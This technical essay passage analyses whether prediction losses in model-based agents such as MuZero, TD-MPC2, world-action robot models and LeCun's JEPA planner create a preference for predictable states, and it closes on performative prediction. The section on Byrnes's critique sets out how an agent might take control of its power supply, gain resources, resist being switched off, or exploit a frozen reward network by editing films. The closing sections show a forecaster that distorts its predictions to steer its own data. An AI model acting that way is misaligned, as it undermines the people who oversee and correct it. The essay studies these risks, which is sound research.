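An agent that could always predict its return accurately would have a low value loss. To see whether training pushes MuZero toward this, suppose the quiet room from the earlier example pays 1.0, and the noisy room pays 2.4 for heads and nothing for tails, an average of 1.2. Board-game MuZero uses a squared error, so the best value prediction for the noisy room is 1.2. Even with that prediction, the expected loss is 1.44 in the noisy room, compared with zero in the quiet room. In the earlier terms, there is an incentive under the value loss to enter the quiet room.

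Training doesn't act on it, because the target $z$ is a stored number:

$$\nabla_w\,\ell^v(z,v)=\frac{\partial \ell^v}{\partial v}\,\nabla_w v.$$

This gradient moves the prediction towards the return and has no term for changing behaviour to bring the return closer to the prediction. The search visits the noisy room more often because 1.2 is greater than 1.0, and the policy output learns to do the same.

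On Atari, MuZero also replays positions more often when the return differed from the search's estimate, and these positions would include many visits to the noisy room. But it scales down the loss on them by the same factor, so the average gradient doesn't change.

The Atari version does have a subtler bias towards steady returns. Scores differ widely between games, so the network learns rewards and values on a compressed scale, on which a positive number $x$ becomes $\sqrt{x+1}-1+0.001x$. It predicts the average on that scale and then reverses the compression. This gives the correct value, 1.0, for the quiet room. For the noisy room, the compressed returns are 0.846 and 0, their average is 0.423, and reversing the compression gives 1.02 instead of 1.2. If the noisy room gave a return of 12 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the true average would still be 1.2, but the estimate would fall to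 0.59 and the agent would choose the quiet room.

No amount of further training would correct this, so the loss is not value-neutral in a game with random rewards. But it penalises spread in the returns, and an unpredictable picture with a steady reward would incur no penalty. The effect is probably small in Atari games because they are close to deterministic.

### The bias in random environments

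A better-known distortion comes from the way the value loss pairs predictions with outcomes. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proved that in a random environment this loss can settle on wrong values even if the model is perfect. The loss compares the value of a state that the model reached with the return from the state that the environment reached, which may be a different one. Say a coin toss leads either to a good state worth 10 or to a bad one worth 0. When the model samples the good state and the recording continues from the bad one, training pulls the good state's value towards 0. On average, both values end up at 5, so the agent would have no incentive to give up reward to move from the bad state to the good one.

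MuZero's full loss also contains a term for $k=0$, which compares each recorded position with its own return. No sampled state comes between the two, so this term should limit the damage.

The model suffers as well as the values. Write $\hat x$ for the state that the model samples and $x'$ for the one that occurred. For independent samples,

$$\mathbb E\big[(V(\hat x)-V(x'))^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E V(\hat x)-\mathbb E V(x')\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\,V(\hat x)+\mathrm{Var}\,V(x').$$

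The first term is the error that training should remove, and the last comes from the environment. The middle term depends on the model, which can reduce it by predicting less variation than there really is.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example. A fair coin sends the agent to state A or state C. In A, pressing left gives a reward of 1 and pressing right gives 0. In C, the rewards are reversed. The data come from an agent that pressed at random. The true model samples A or C, so its reward prediction is wrong half the time and its expected squared error is 1/2. A false model always sends the agent to a state B, where either button gives a reward of 0.5. Its prediction is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 1/4, and minimizing the loss selects the false model.

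A policy that observes which state it has reached and presses the right button earns 1, but the false model values this policy at 1/2. If a third option gave a certain reward of 0.7, an agent that planned with this model would choose it and earn 0.3 less than it could have. The agent still ranks options by predicted reward, but the training loss makes the model undervalue the unpredictable option, and even infinite data would not correct this. The log-loss from the first section doesn't have this problem, because the true probabilities minimise it.

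Voelcker and colleagues measured the effect on performance by adding noise to the actions of a simulated humanoid that has to run. A little noise made no difference. At the highest noise level, the agent with the MuZero-style loss did no better than a baseline whose model training ignored values. The performance of an agent using IterVAML, a related loss that trains only the model, declined less. Strong noise makes running harder for any agent, so the gap between the MuZero-style and IterVAML agents is better evidence than the MuZero-style agent's decline.

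*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) later narrowed this finding by tracing the bias to models that sample their next state. Deterministic models, including MuZero's original dynamics function, don't have the bias, even in random environments. To correct it in sampling models, Voelcker and colleagues draw several states, estimate the variance of the predicted values and subtract it from the loss. With a MuZero-style loss, this correction clearly improved performance on humanoid tasks but made less difference on tasks with a simulated dog.

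### What the learned model knows about other policies

MuZero trains its model on recordings of its own play. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) examines how well such a model can be used to evaluate other policies. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all in deterministic versions, so the bias just described did not affect the results. They then compared the reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned.

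Predictions for an agent's own behaviour were close to perfect over short stretches and got worse over longer ones. Errors were larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate in evaluating the better policies that the same agents later learned. This limits planning, because a search can't find a good policy that the model predicts will do badly.

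He and colleagues tested this by searching without the network's proposals, giving every action the same starting probability. They also replaced the learned values at the end of each simulation with random play inside the model. With the learned model, this search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When they restored the proposals in Cart Pole, the search kept to more familiar actions, and the model's errors along the searched paths were smaller.

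In MuZero, an action gets a high starting probability because earlier searches visited it often, and they did so mainly because of its predicted value. The search's bias toward such actions therefore mainly reflects value, though it can look like a preference for predictable futures, as can Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from its imitation policy.

### Adding a self-prediction loss to the shared layers

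Rewards and values can be a thin source of information, particularly early in training, when the value estimates are poor and rewards may be rare. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues developed from MuZero in 2021, adds a consistency loss that compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of what the agent then observed. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control by Hansen and colleagues, uses a similar loss. In its simplest form, which Voelcker and colleagues used in their 2023 experiments, it is

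$$\ell^c=\sum_k\big\lVert g^k(h(o_t),a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+k})-\mathrm{SG}\{h(o_{t+k})\}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $g^k$ means $k$ applications of the dynamics function.

The stop-gradient prevents the loss from moving the later encoding towards the prediction, but the encoder still receives a gradient through the starting state $h(o_t)$. Jiang warns of the same incentive as in Dreamer, for encodings that are easy to predict because they leave out information. In the extreme case, every image gets the same code and the loss is zero. The stop-gradient removes the most direct way for the loss to cause this but can't rule it out, since the same encoder produces both the starting state and the target. The reward loss discourages this outcome, as in Dreamer, and here the value loss does too.

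| Loss | Weights that it updates |
|---|---|
| MuZero and EfficientZero: reward | representation, dynamics |
| MuZero and EfficientZero: value and policy | representation, dynamics, prediction |
| EfficientZero: consistency | representation (through the starting state), dynamics |
| TD-MPC2: consistency, reward and value | encoder, dynamics, and the reward and value networks |
| TD-MPC2: policy | policy network only |

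TD-MPC2 thus partly separates prediction from action, unlike MuZero. Its policy network learns to pick actions with a high estimated value, and the gradient from this objective updates only the policy network. When the agent acts, a planner starts from the policy's suggestions and adjusts them to increase the predicted return. The consistency loss affects both the policy and the planner by changing the latent states they use, but neither is rewarded for keeping that loss low.

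This indirect influence can be large. In the 2025 experiments by Voelcker and colleagues, agents needed the self-prediction loss to make meaningful progress on the humanoid tasks. In their 2023 experiments, adding a value-aware loss to the self-prediction loss improved performance decisively only on the hardest task, humanoid running.

In a random environment, however, self-prediction can conflict with accurate value estimates. A deterministic model that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible encodings. Suppose the encoder represents heads as $+1$ and tails as $-1$, and both outcomes are worth 1.2. The model predicts 0, an encoding that never occurs. If the value network assigns 0.5 to that encoding, the planner will avoid the noisy room, and if it assigns 2, the planner will overrate the room. Voelcker and colleagues show that the value of the average encoding is guaranteed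 to equal the average value only if value is a linear function of the encoding (plus a constant). A value loss on predicted states, like MuZero's, can correct the value assigned to 0. Even without that correction, the error can go in either direction, so it can't amount to a general preference for predictable rooms.

The policy can also influence the model. In MuZero, the policy loss shapes the latent states. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber designed Policy-Shaped Prediction, a 2024 method built on DreamerV3, so that the policy would influence what the model learns. It gives more weight in the image loss to the parts of the picture that most affect the policy's output, so that the model doesn't spend its capacity on an intricate but irrelevant background. The reward stays the same. One possible risk is that a detail the policy has always ignored stays poorly modelled, so the policy has little chance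 of learning that it matters.

### Robots that learn video and action together

Robotics researchers have extended this sharing to world-action models, networks that predict both what a robot's camera will see and what the robot should do. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes several variants. GR-1 learns to predict images and actions together, but needs to output only the actions when it runs. Cosmos Policy also predicts values and uses its forecasts to compare candidate actions.

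Most of these models learn from demonstrations, so their policy imitates instead of maximising reward. Zhu writes the task as predicting the next observation $o'$ and the action $a$ jointly, given the history $h$ (for brevity, the formula leaves out the instruction). The joint loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\ln p(o',a\mid h)=-\ln\pi(a\mid h)-\ln p(o'\mid h,a).$$

In a recording, both the action and the observation are fixed. The action loss trains the network to act as the demonstrator did, and the observation loss trains it to predict what followed. If the demonstrator tipped out a box of screws, the observation loss will be large however good the model is, but the action loss still trains the robot to tip out the box.

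Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, ran a clean ablation of the video part. They attached an action network with a billion parameters to a pretrained video generator with five billion. Both learn to remove noise, one from demonstrated actions and the other from future frames, with the total loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{act}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{vid}}.$$

The action network can read the video network's features for the current image, but not the future frames. The system therefore skips video generation when controlling the robot and produces its actions in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 milliseconds for a variant that generates the future frames first. For the ablation, Yuan and colleagues kept the architecture and removed only $\mathcal L_{\text{vid}}$.

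Two other papers report similar comparisons. *MoWAM* (2026) compares versions trained with and without future video, both of which still forecast the robot's motion. *SmolWAM* (2026) removes the losses on future images, future robot states and values together, so its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image loss.

| System and test | Success with future prediction | Without |
|---|---|---|
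| Fast-WAM, two-armed tasks (RoboTwin) | 91.8% | 83.8% |
| Fast-WAM, general manipulation (LIBERO) | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| MoWAM | 76.0% | 33.1% |
| SmolWAM | 95.5% | 89.3% |

On a real robot folding towels, Fast-WAM succeeded 10% of the time without the video loss. The effect varied widely between tasks. In RoboTwin's uncluttered scenes, removing the loss cut success at passing a block from one hand to the other from 95% to 58%, but barely changed success at putting a can in a basket (71% and 72%). Generating the future before acting made little difference in these simulations. The two variants that did so scored 90.6% and 91.3% on RoboTwin. Most of the benefit must therefore come from how the video loss changes the shared features during training.

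*iWAM* (2026) freezes its video model, as Dreamer 4 freezes its transformer, and trains the action network on the video model's internal activations.

### Better knowledge or changed preferences

The ablation results are best explained by better knowledge, since a robot that has learned how a towel folds should fold it better. All the video came from fixed recordings, so the robot's choices could not lower $\mathcal L_{\text{vid}}$, and the actions to imitate were the same with and without this loss. Success rates alone can't prove this explanation, because a robot that preferred predictable movements might also drop fewer things, but the loss gives no reason to expect that preference.

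Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization*, where they trained a model to predict failures. They started with a trained Fast-WAM that controlled a simulated robot hand, and collected its successful and failed attempts. Training only on the actions from successful attempts gave 86.7% success at watering a plant and 72.0% at folding glasses. Adding the videos of those attempts raised the rates to 88.7% and 74.0%. Adding videos of failures, without imitating the failed actions, raised them to 90.7% and 77.3%. If learning to predict an outcome made a policy more likely to bring it about, training on the failure videos should have lowered these rates.

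The steps are small, and because each figure comes from 150 trials, two percentage points is a difference of only three trials. The videos also carried labels for success and failure, and when progress stalled, the system shifted its actions towards those it associated with the success label. Without this adjustment, the fully trained model succeeded in 86.7% and 73.3% of trials, about the same as with no video training. So the gain seems to have needed both the prediction training and an explicit signal about which outcome to favour, which fits the view that the system gained knowledge from prediction but got its preference from the label.

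A direct test would need a task with two equally good solutions, such as moving a ball to a tray by carrying it or by rolling it over a bumpy surface. Demonstrators would use each method half the time and succeed equally often. Researchers would train copies of the network with different values of $\lambda$ and count how often each copy carried the ball. If the video loss only adds knowledge, both methods should become more reliable and the copies should still carry the ball about half the time. If it changes preferences, carrying should become more common as $\lambda$ rises.

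Limited capacity could produce the same shift, because a small network may learn the easier method better. The researchers would have to repeat the test with larger networks and more demonstrations to see whether the shift disappears. They would also need to check for interference between the losses. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) warns that these losses are hard to balance.

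### Language-model agents

A language model can learn to act and to predict the results with a single loss. Zhu notes that predicting the next token (a word or part of one) can train a policy, a model of the environment, or a model that guesses which action led to an outcome, depending on what comes before the token in the text. For example, an agent that uses a shopping site by typing commands can be trained on transcripts that alternate between commands and the pages that came back. It learns what to type by predicting the command tokens, and it learns what happens next by predicting the page tokens, such as the error produced by checking out with an empty basket.

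For a page $o'$ that followed a command $a$, the loss is $-\ln p_w(o'\mid h,a)$. The command is already in the transcript, so the gradient makes the page more likely given that command and has no term for choosing commands with more predictable pages. Because the weights are shared, learning about pages will still change how likely the agent is to type each command. Pages are also much longer than commands, so they could dominate training. But neither effect inherently favours commands with predictable pages.

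A preference for predictability can appear later, when the agent generates text. Suppose it has learned to enter the noisy room with probability 0.6 and the quiet one with probability 0.4, as its demonstrators did. Entering the quiet room and seeing the lamp has probability $0.4\times1=0.4$. Entering the noisy room and seeing heads has probability $0.6\times0.5=0.3$, and the same is true for tails. A program that searches for the most probable combination of action and result will therefore always choose the quiet room, even though the model is perfect and every training loss was value-neutral. Real pages can have far more than two possible wordings, which would make the effect much stronger. Choosing the command before predicting the page avoids this preference.

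## Planning against a written cost: LeCun's proposal and joint-embedding world models

A designer can also keep prediction loss from shaping a policy by not training one. Instead, the designer writes a cost function, and at each step the agent searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a complete agent design based on this idea. LeCun presented it as a vision rather than a working system, but V-JEPA 2, a later model he helped develop, implements part of it on real robots.

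### Six modules and one search

LeCun's agent has six modules. Perception estimates the state of the world from the sensors, and the world model predicts how that state will change under a proposed sequence of actions. The cost module gives each state a number. LeCun calls this number the state's energy and describes it as the agent's discomfort. The actor searches for actions that keep the total energy low. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

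The cost has a fixed part and a learned part:

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The terms $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are intrinsic costs, which the designer hard-wires. A robot might have one for a low battery and another for too much force on a joint. The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ make up the critic, which learns from the memory to predict future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$.

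To plan, the actor solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}C(\hat s_t),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=P_\phi(\hat s_t,a_t),$$

where $P_\phi$ is the world model and $\hat s_0$ is the current state. The agent replans after every action or every few. The world model learns from a different minimisation,

$$\min_\phi\ D\big(s_{t+1},\,P_\phi(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

in which $D$ measures the distance between the state that occurred and the state that the model predicted. Planning varies only the actions and treats $\phi$ as a constant. The training loss can't appear in the planning problem, because a planned future, like Dreamer's imagined rollouts, has no observed $s_{t+1}$ to compare with.

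The actor can use gradients of the cost that pass back through the world model, as the first Dreamer did, but here the gradients change only a list of actions, not any weights. In LeCun's proposal, the agent can also save computation by training a policy network to reproduce the actions that the search finds. This network learns the planner's preferences, much as MuZero's policy output learns those of its tree search.

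LeCun uses "energy" for both the cost and the world model's prediction error, which can obscure the separation between them. When he writes that the agent acts to stay in low-energy states, he means states with low cost. If he meant low prediction error, the sentence would describe an agent that seeks predictable states.

One option in the paper does favour predictable results. When the world model can generate several possible futures, LeCun allows the planner to minimise a combination of the average cost and its variance. Suppose, in the two-room example, that the noisy room gives a reward of 2.4 for heads and nothing for tails, and that each unit of reward counts as a cost of −1. The noisy room then has an average cost of −1.2 and a variance of 1.44, compared with −1.0 and 0 for the quiet room. The planner chooses the quiet room once the weight on variance exceeds about 0.14. But if the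 noisy room gave a reward of 1.2 for both heads and tails, the planner would enter it at any weight, although the coin would be just as hard to predict. The planner is averse to risk in the cost, which is unrelated to the model's training loss.

### LeCun's case for a fixed cost

Much of LeCun's argument is about efficient learning. A reward is a single number, so an agent that learns only from rewards needs a great many trials. Predicting observations teaches an agent far more per hour of experience, and the agent can reuse the same world model for many tasks by changing the cost. A written cost also has a known derivative, whereas an agent has to estimate how its actions affect a reward that comes from the environment.

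LeCun also thinks that writing an objective is easier than programming a behaviour, and more robust because the agent can find another way to meet the objective when conditions change. He thinks the intrinsic cost must not learn, because that could lead to "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". It can include guardrail terms that raise the cost of dangerous situations, such as being near extreme heat or wielding a dangerous tool. He warns against giving the configurator elaborate control over the intrinsic cost, since this could make the guardrails unreliable.

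A guardrail of this kind adds cost to an outcome but doesn't forbid it. If driving through a crowd lowers a delivery robot's other costs by 3 units and the guardrail adds 2, the robot drives through the crowd. The guardrail is also computed from predicted states, so a collision that the world model fails to predict adds nothing to the plan's cost.

LeCun suggests a way for prediction error to influence the agent's behavior. His examples of intrinsic costs include curiosity, which would send the agent to situations where the world model's predictions are still inexact or uncertain, giving the model more varied data. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes agents that predict how reliable their predictions are and try the actions whose outcomes they are unsure of.

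A curiosity term would enter the cost with a negative sign, so the agent would seek out what it can't yet predict. The cost's formula would stay fixed, but the cost of entering a given room would rise as the model learned what was in it. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that prediction error stays out of the agent's objective, because the designer chooses which terms the cost includes.

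### Predicting latent states instead of pixels

LeCun's preferred world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. He argues that no model can predict every pixel of a future video frame, such as the position of each leaf on a windy day, and that trying to do so wastes effort. A JEPA encodes both the present $x$ and the future $y$, and predicts one encoding from the other:

$$\ell=D\big(E(y),\,P_\phi(E(x),z)\big).$$

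Here $E$ is the encoder, and $z$ is an optional extra input for information missing from $x$. In LeCun's example, a car approaches a fork in the road, and $z$ specifies whether it turns left or right. The encodings describe the car's position and speed but leave out the trees along the road. In the conversation with Manyika, he compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

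The encoder can trivially minimize this loss on its own by giving every image the same code, as came up with EfficientZero. LeCun therefore wants training to keep as much information in the codes as possible. VICReg, a method he recommends, keeps the spread of each number in the code above a threshold and discourages different numbers from duplicating one another.

To see what this protects, suppose the code has room for only one number. If the number records a fair coin flip as $+1$ or $-1$, it has a spread of 1, but the best prediction is 0 and the squared error is always 1. If it records the position of a swinging pendulum, it can have the same spread with almost no error. Training will therefore keep the pendulum's position and drop the coin flip. If the code has a second number, that number could record the coin flip, because the loss penalises a second copy of the pendulum's position.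 But training may instead use it for something else in the scene that is easier to predict, such as the pendulum's speed.

LeCun acknowledges that the networks' design implicitly determines what the codes leave out. To correct this, he suggests also training the model to predict variables that matter for the task. DreamerV3 already does this with its reward predictor.

### V-JEPA 2 as a robot planner

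*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that combines these parts. It is trained in two stages. In the first, the system learns to predict the encoder's representations of hidden patches of video. The encoder has up to a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. To prevent collapse, the prediction targets come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, with a stop-gradient applied to them.

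In the second stage, Assran and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a new predictor with about 300 million parameters. It learns from less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The recordings include failures and successes and carry no rewards or task labels. Each action is a change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

The user then specifies a task with a photograph $x_g$ of the desired result. Leaving out the gripper's pose and the earlier frames, which the predictor also receives, training and planning solve

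$$\text{training:}\quad \min_\phi\ \lVert P_\phi(x_k,a_k)-E(x_{k+1})\rVert_1,$$

$$\text{planning:}\quad \min_{a_{1:T}}\ \lVert P_\phi(x_k,a_{1:T})-E(x_g)\rVert_1.$$

Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to what happened, while planning adjusts the actions to bring the predicted outcome closer to what the user wants. Planning is easy to mistake for minimising prediction error because training and planning both use the sum of absolute differences between two latent states. For example, leaving a cup on the table is perfectly predictable but scores badly if the goal photograph shows the cup on a shelf.

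The planner samples many action sequences, picks the best few, samples again around those, and repeats. Assran and colleagues limit each movement to about 13 centimetres because the training data contain few larger ones. This limit keeps the arm to movements that the model predicts more accurately. Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from its imitation policy has a similar effect, and neither depends on the model's error.

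They tested the planner in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, which received the same kind of goal image.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
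| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

The planner needed help from the researchers, who gave it two intermediate photographs as well as the final one for picking and placing, and tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Planning in the latent states of Cosmos, a video generator, took four minutes per action instead of 16 seconds and never completed a pick-and-place task. But the Cosmos planner used only a tenth as many samples per round of search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of joint-embedding prediction.

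Unpredictable results can still distort the planner's scores. The predictor gives a single prediction for each action, and minimising absolute error makes each number in that prediction a median of the possible outcomes. In a simple example, the latent state records only where a ball stops. One push sends the ball 10 centimetres left of the target 40% of the time, 10 centimetres right of it 40% of the time, and onto the target 20% of the time. The median is on the target, so the planner scores the push as perfect, although the average miss is 8 centimetres. Another push stops the ball 10 centimetres short 60% of the time and otherwise hits the target. The planner scores this push as a 10-centimetre miss, although the average is 6. As with the self-prediction losses in the previous section, the planner can either underestimate or overestimate the average miss.

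Other work in 2026 applies joint-embedding prediction to agents that don't plan this way. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) uses latent states of this type to build world-action models. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed DreamerV3's image reconstruction loss and trained the model to predict the encoder's output instead. Their agent scored 16.2% on Crafter, a lightweight version of Minecraft, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3. Without the new loss, its score fell to 3.2%.

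### Outcomes that the cost cannot distinguish

Prediction loss never enters V-JEPA 2's planning cost, but it shaped the space in which the planner measures distance. If the encoder gives two outcomes the same latent state, then every cost computed from latent states treats them as equal:

$$E(x)=E(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad C(E(x))=C(E(x')).$$

Suppose a kitchen robot puts a glass dish on a shelf. Setting it down quickly leaves a hairline crack one time in five, and setting it down slowly never does. Cracks are almost impossible to predict from video, so prediction training may produce an encoder that leaves them out. In the encoder's output, a cracked dish on the shelf then matches the goal photograph as well as an intact one. If time is the only other cost, at 0.1 for the quick method and 0.2 for the slow one, the planner chooses the quick method. If the planner could also count a cost of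 5 for each crack, the quick method's expected cost would be $0.1+0.2\times5=1.1$, and the planner would choose the slow one.

So the planner accepts an unpredictable danger too readily, which is the opposite of a preference for predictability. The Dreamer agent whose world model omitted the coin instead avoided the noisy room, because it could no longer use the coin's face to earn reward. The direction of the effect depends on whether the missing detail is a danger or an opportunity.

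An encoder can also represent a detail too weakly to affect the plan. V-JEPA 2 uses 1,408 numbers to describe each of a frame's 256 patches, and the planning cost adds up the differences across all of them. A crack that mostly affects one or two patches could add less to the cost than a shadow that moves across fifty.

A sensor could solve the problem without making cracks predictable. If a microphone detected each crack and the intrinsic cost included its signal, the critic could learn that a fast-descending dish leads to a cost of 1.0 on average. But LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the perceived state as its input, so perception would have to preserve the microphone's signal. If it didn't, the memory would contain no cost for cracked dishes for the critic to learn from. The prediction loss isn't fully value-neutral here, for the same reason as in DreamFormer.

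The experiments on these systems offer only indirect evidence of how often this happens. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the information in the latent states limits what the planner can do. To see what V-JEPA 2's encoder retains, they trained small classifiers on its frozen output. These recognised everyday hand movements with 77.3% accuracy, well ahead of the other encoders tested, and objects in photographs with 85.1% accuracy, somewhat behind the best. The encoder clearly retains much of the information needed to identify broad categories of object and movement, but these results are a poor guide to whether it retains information about rare faults.

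Hauri and Zenke came closer by blocking the gradients of reward prediction, so that rewards no longer shaped the latent states. The Crafter score fell from 16.2% to 12.7%, perhaps because the reward gradients had preserved useful details that joint-embedding prediction alone leaves out. The drop is modest, though, and the spreads across seven runs overlap slightly (2.1 points for the full agent and 1.6 for the agent with blocked gradients).

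Researchers could measure the effect directly by training several encoders, each on a different set of videos. Cracks would be equally common and equally visible in every set, but easier to foresee in some than in others. The researchers would then compare the latent distance between cracked and intact dishes across encoders. If the distance shrank as cracks became harder to foresee, prediction training would be removing cracks from the encoding because they are unpredictable, rather than because they are small or rare. Running the planner with each encoder would show whether the difference changes what the robot does.

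### Byrnes's criticism of the cost

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the main danger in LeCun's design comes from the intrinsic cost and the critic (*LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2023). LeCun's examples of intrinsic costs include hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that has to keep its battery charged, and predicts that people may refuse to recharge it, has a reason to take control of its power supply. Byrnes argues that removing these three terms wouldn't be enough. A capable agent may need curiosity, and even the goal of designing a better solar cell gives an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

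LeCun also suggests terms that would make an agent sociable or kind, such as a low cost when people nearby are joyful. He doesn't say how to build such a term, so Byrnes imagines a likely method in which people label video frames for signs of joy or pain, and engineers train a network on the labels, freeze it and install it in the cost module. The network would have to judge situations unlike any that people had labelled, and the critic would have to judge plans unlike anything the agent had experienced. The planner makes both problems worse, because its search for low-cost plans will also find plans that are wrongly assigned a low cost. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent edits films of happy people until some odd texture produces an extreme score. Freezing the network prevents the drift that worries LeCun but also preserves the network's mistakes.

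All of this could happen even with a perfect world model, so keeping prediction loss out of the cost does not prevent it. V-JEPA 2's robot experiments hardly test the argument, because a person supplies every goal image and the search covers only small movements of one arm.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's architecture to meet these objections. The post acknowledges that the result wouldn't be provably safe, but notes that neither are other practical methods, including training on human feedback. That is a fair point about the standard of proof, but it gives no reason to expect the modified cost to judge unfamiliar situations correctly. The post also agrees with Byrnes that LeCun is too confident that the problem is easy. LeCun told Manyika that people will remain the "boss" of AI systems, even ones better at solving individual problems,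 but this assumes people will have the control that Byrnes doubts the cost can provide.

The critic scores a plan by its predicted latent states, so its cost estimates depend on the world model, although Byrnes treats the cost and the world model as separate problems. If the encoder gives a new and dangerous situation the same latent state as a familiar, safe one, the critic will assign both the same cost, however carefully the designers wrote the intrinsic terms.

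## The policy chooses the data on which the world model is scored

V-JEPA 2's world model learned from data that people had already recorded, so its planner had no influence on that data. Most reinforcement learning agents collect their own data and put it in a replay buffer, a store of past steps that training samples from. Because the policy depends on the model's forecasts, the model affects which data it receives next, even if no gradient passes between them. For example, if a household robot's model forecasts little reward in the garage, the robot stops going there and stops collecting data about it.

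The policy chooses the data, so a low loss can come from a good model or from an agent that stays where prediction is easy. Whether training favours such an agent depends on how the training method handles the model's effect on the data it is scored on.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

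The theory starts from a distribution map $\mathcal D$. For each setting $\phi$ of the model's parameters, $\mathcal D(\phi)$ is the distribution of data that would result from using that model. With $\ell(z;\phi)$ for the model's loss on a data point $z$, there are two ways to define a good model:

$$\text{stable:}\quad \phi_S=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\phi_S)}\,\ell(z;\phi),$$

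$$\text{optimal:}\quad \phi_O=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\phi)}\,\ell(z;\phi).$$

A performatively stable model fits the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data would not change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when every candidate is scored on the data its own use would produce. Under the second definition, a model can score better by making the world easier to predict.

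A simplified version of one of their examples has a coin whose odds respond to the forecast. The forecaster gives heads a probability of $\tfrac12+a$, and the true probability is then $\tfrac12+\mu+\varepsilon a$. With squared error as the loss, the stable forecast has $a=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $a=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Take $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$:

| | Forecast of heads | True probability | Expected squared error |
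|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven percentage points. It still scores better than an accurate one, because exaggerating the coin's bias makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

This problem can arise with any strictly proper scoring rule, including squared error. Such a rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that for every such rule, forecasts could affect the outcome in a way that makes a dishonest forecast score best. This can happen even when exactly one honest forecast exists.

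### The term that retraining leaves out

In an agent, the world model's parameters affect the data through the policy. Write $\theta^*(\phi)$ for the policy that training produces from model $\phi$. A model's loss on the data that its own use produces is then $L(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))$, and its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\phi}L(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))=\underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi}}_{\text{data held fixed}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{data shift}}.$$

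*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient in the same way for performative prediction in general. Ordinary retraining follows only the first part, and where that part is zero, the model can be stable without being optimal. The second part, the data-shift term, contains $\partial L/\partial\theta$, the derivative that would steer the policy towards predictable places and that decoupled training ignores. A model trained to follow this term would change its forecasts in ways that move the policy towards those places.

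The two rooms from the first section show how. The quiet room gives a reward of 1.0 and the noisy room 1.2. Suppose the model forecasts a reward of $m$ for the noisy room, and the policy chooses the quiet room with probability $q(m)=1/(1+e^{5(m-1)})$, so it usually picks the room with the higher forecast. Each visit to the noisy room costs 0.693 nats for the coin plus the squared error of the reward forecast. The total loss is

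$$\big(1-q(m)\big)\big[0.693+(m-1.2)^2\big].$$

At the correct forecast, $m=1.2$, the first part of the gradient is zero and ordinary training stops. The data-shift term is $+0.68$, so gradient descent that included it would lower the forecast. At $m=0.8$ the total loss is 0.23 instead of 0.51, because the agent spends most of its time in the quiet room. The forecast is then 0.4 too low, and the agent's average reward falls from 1.15 to 1.05.

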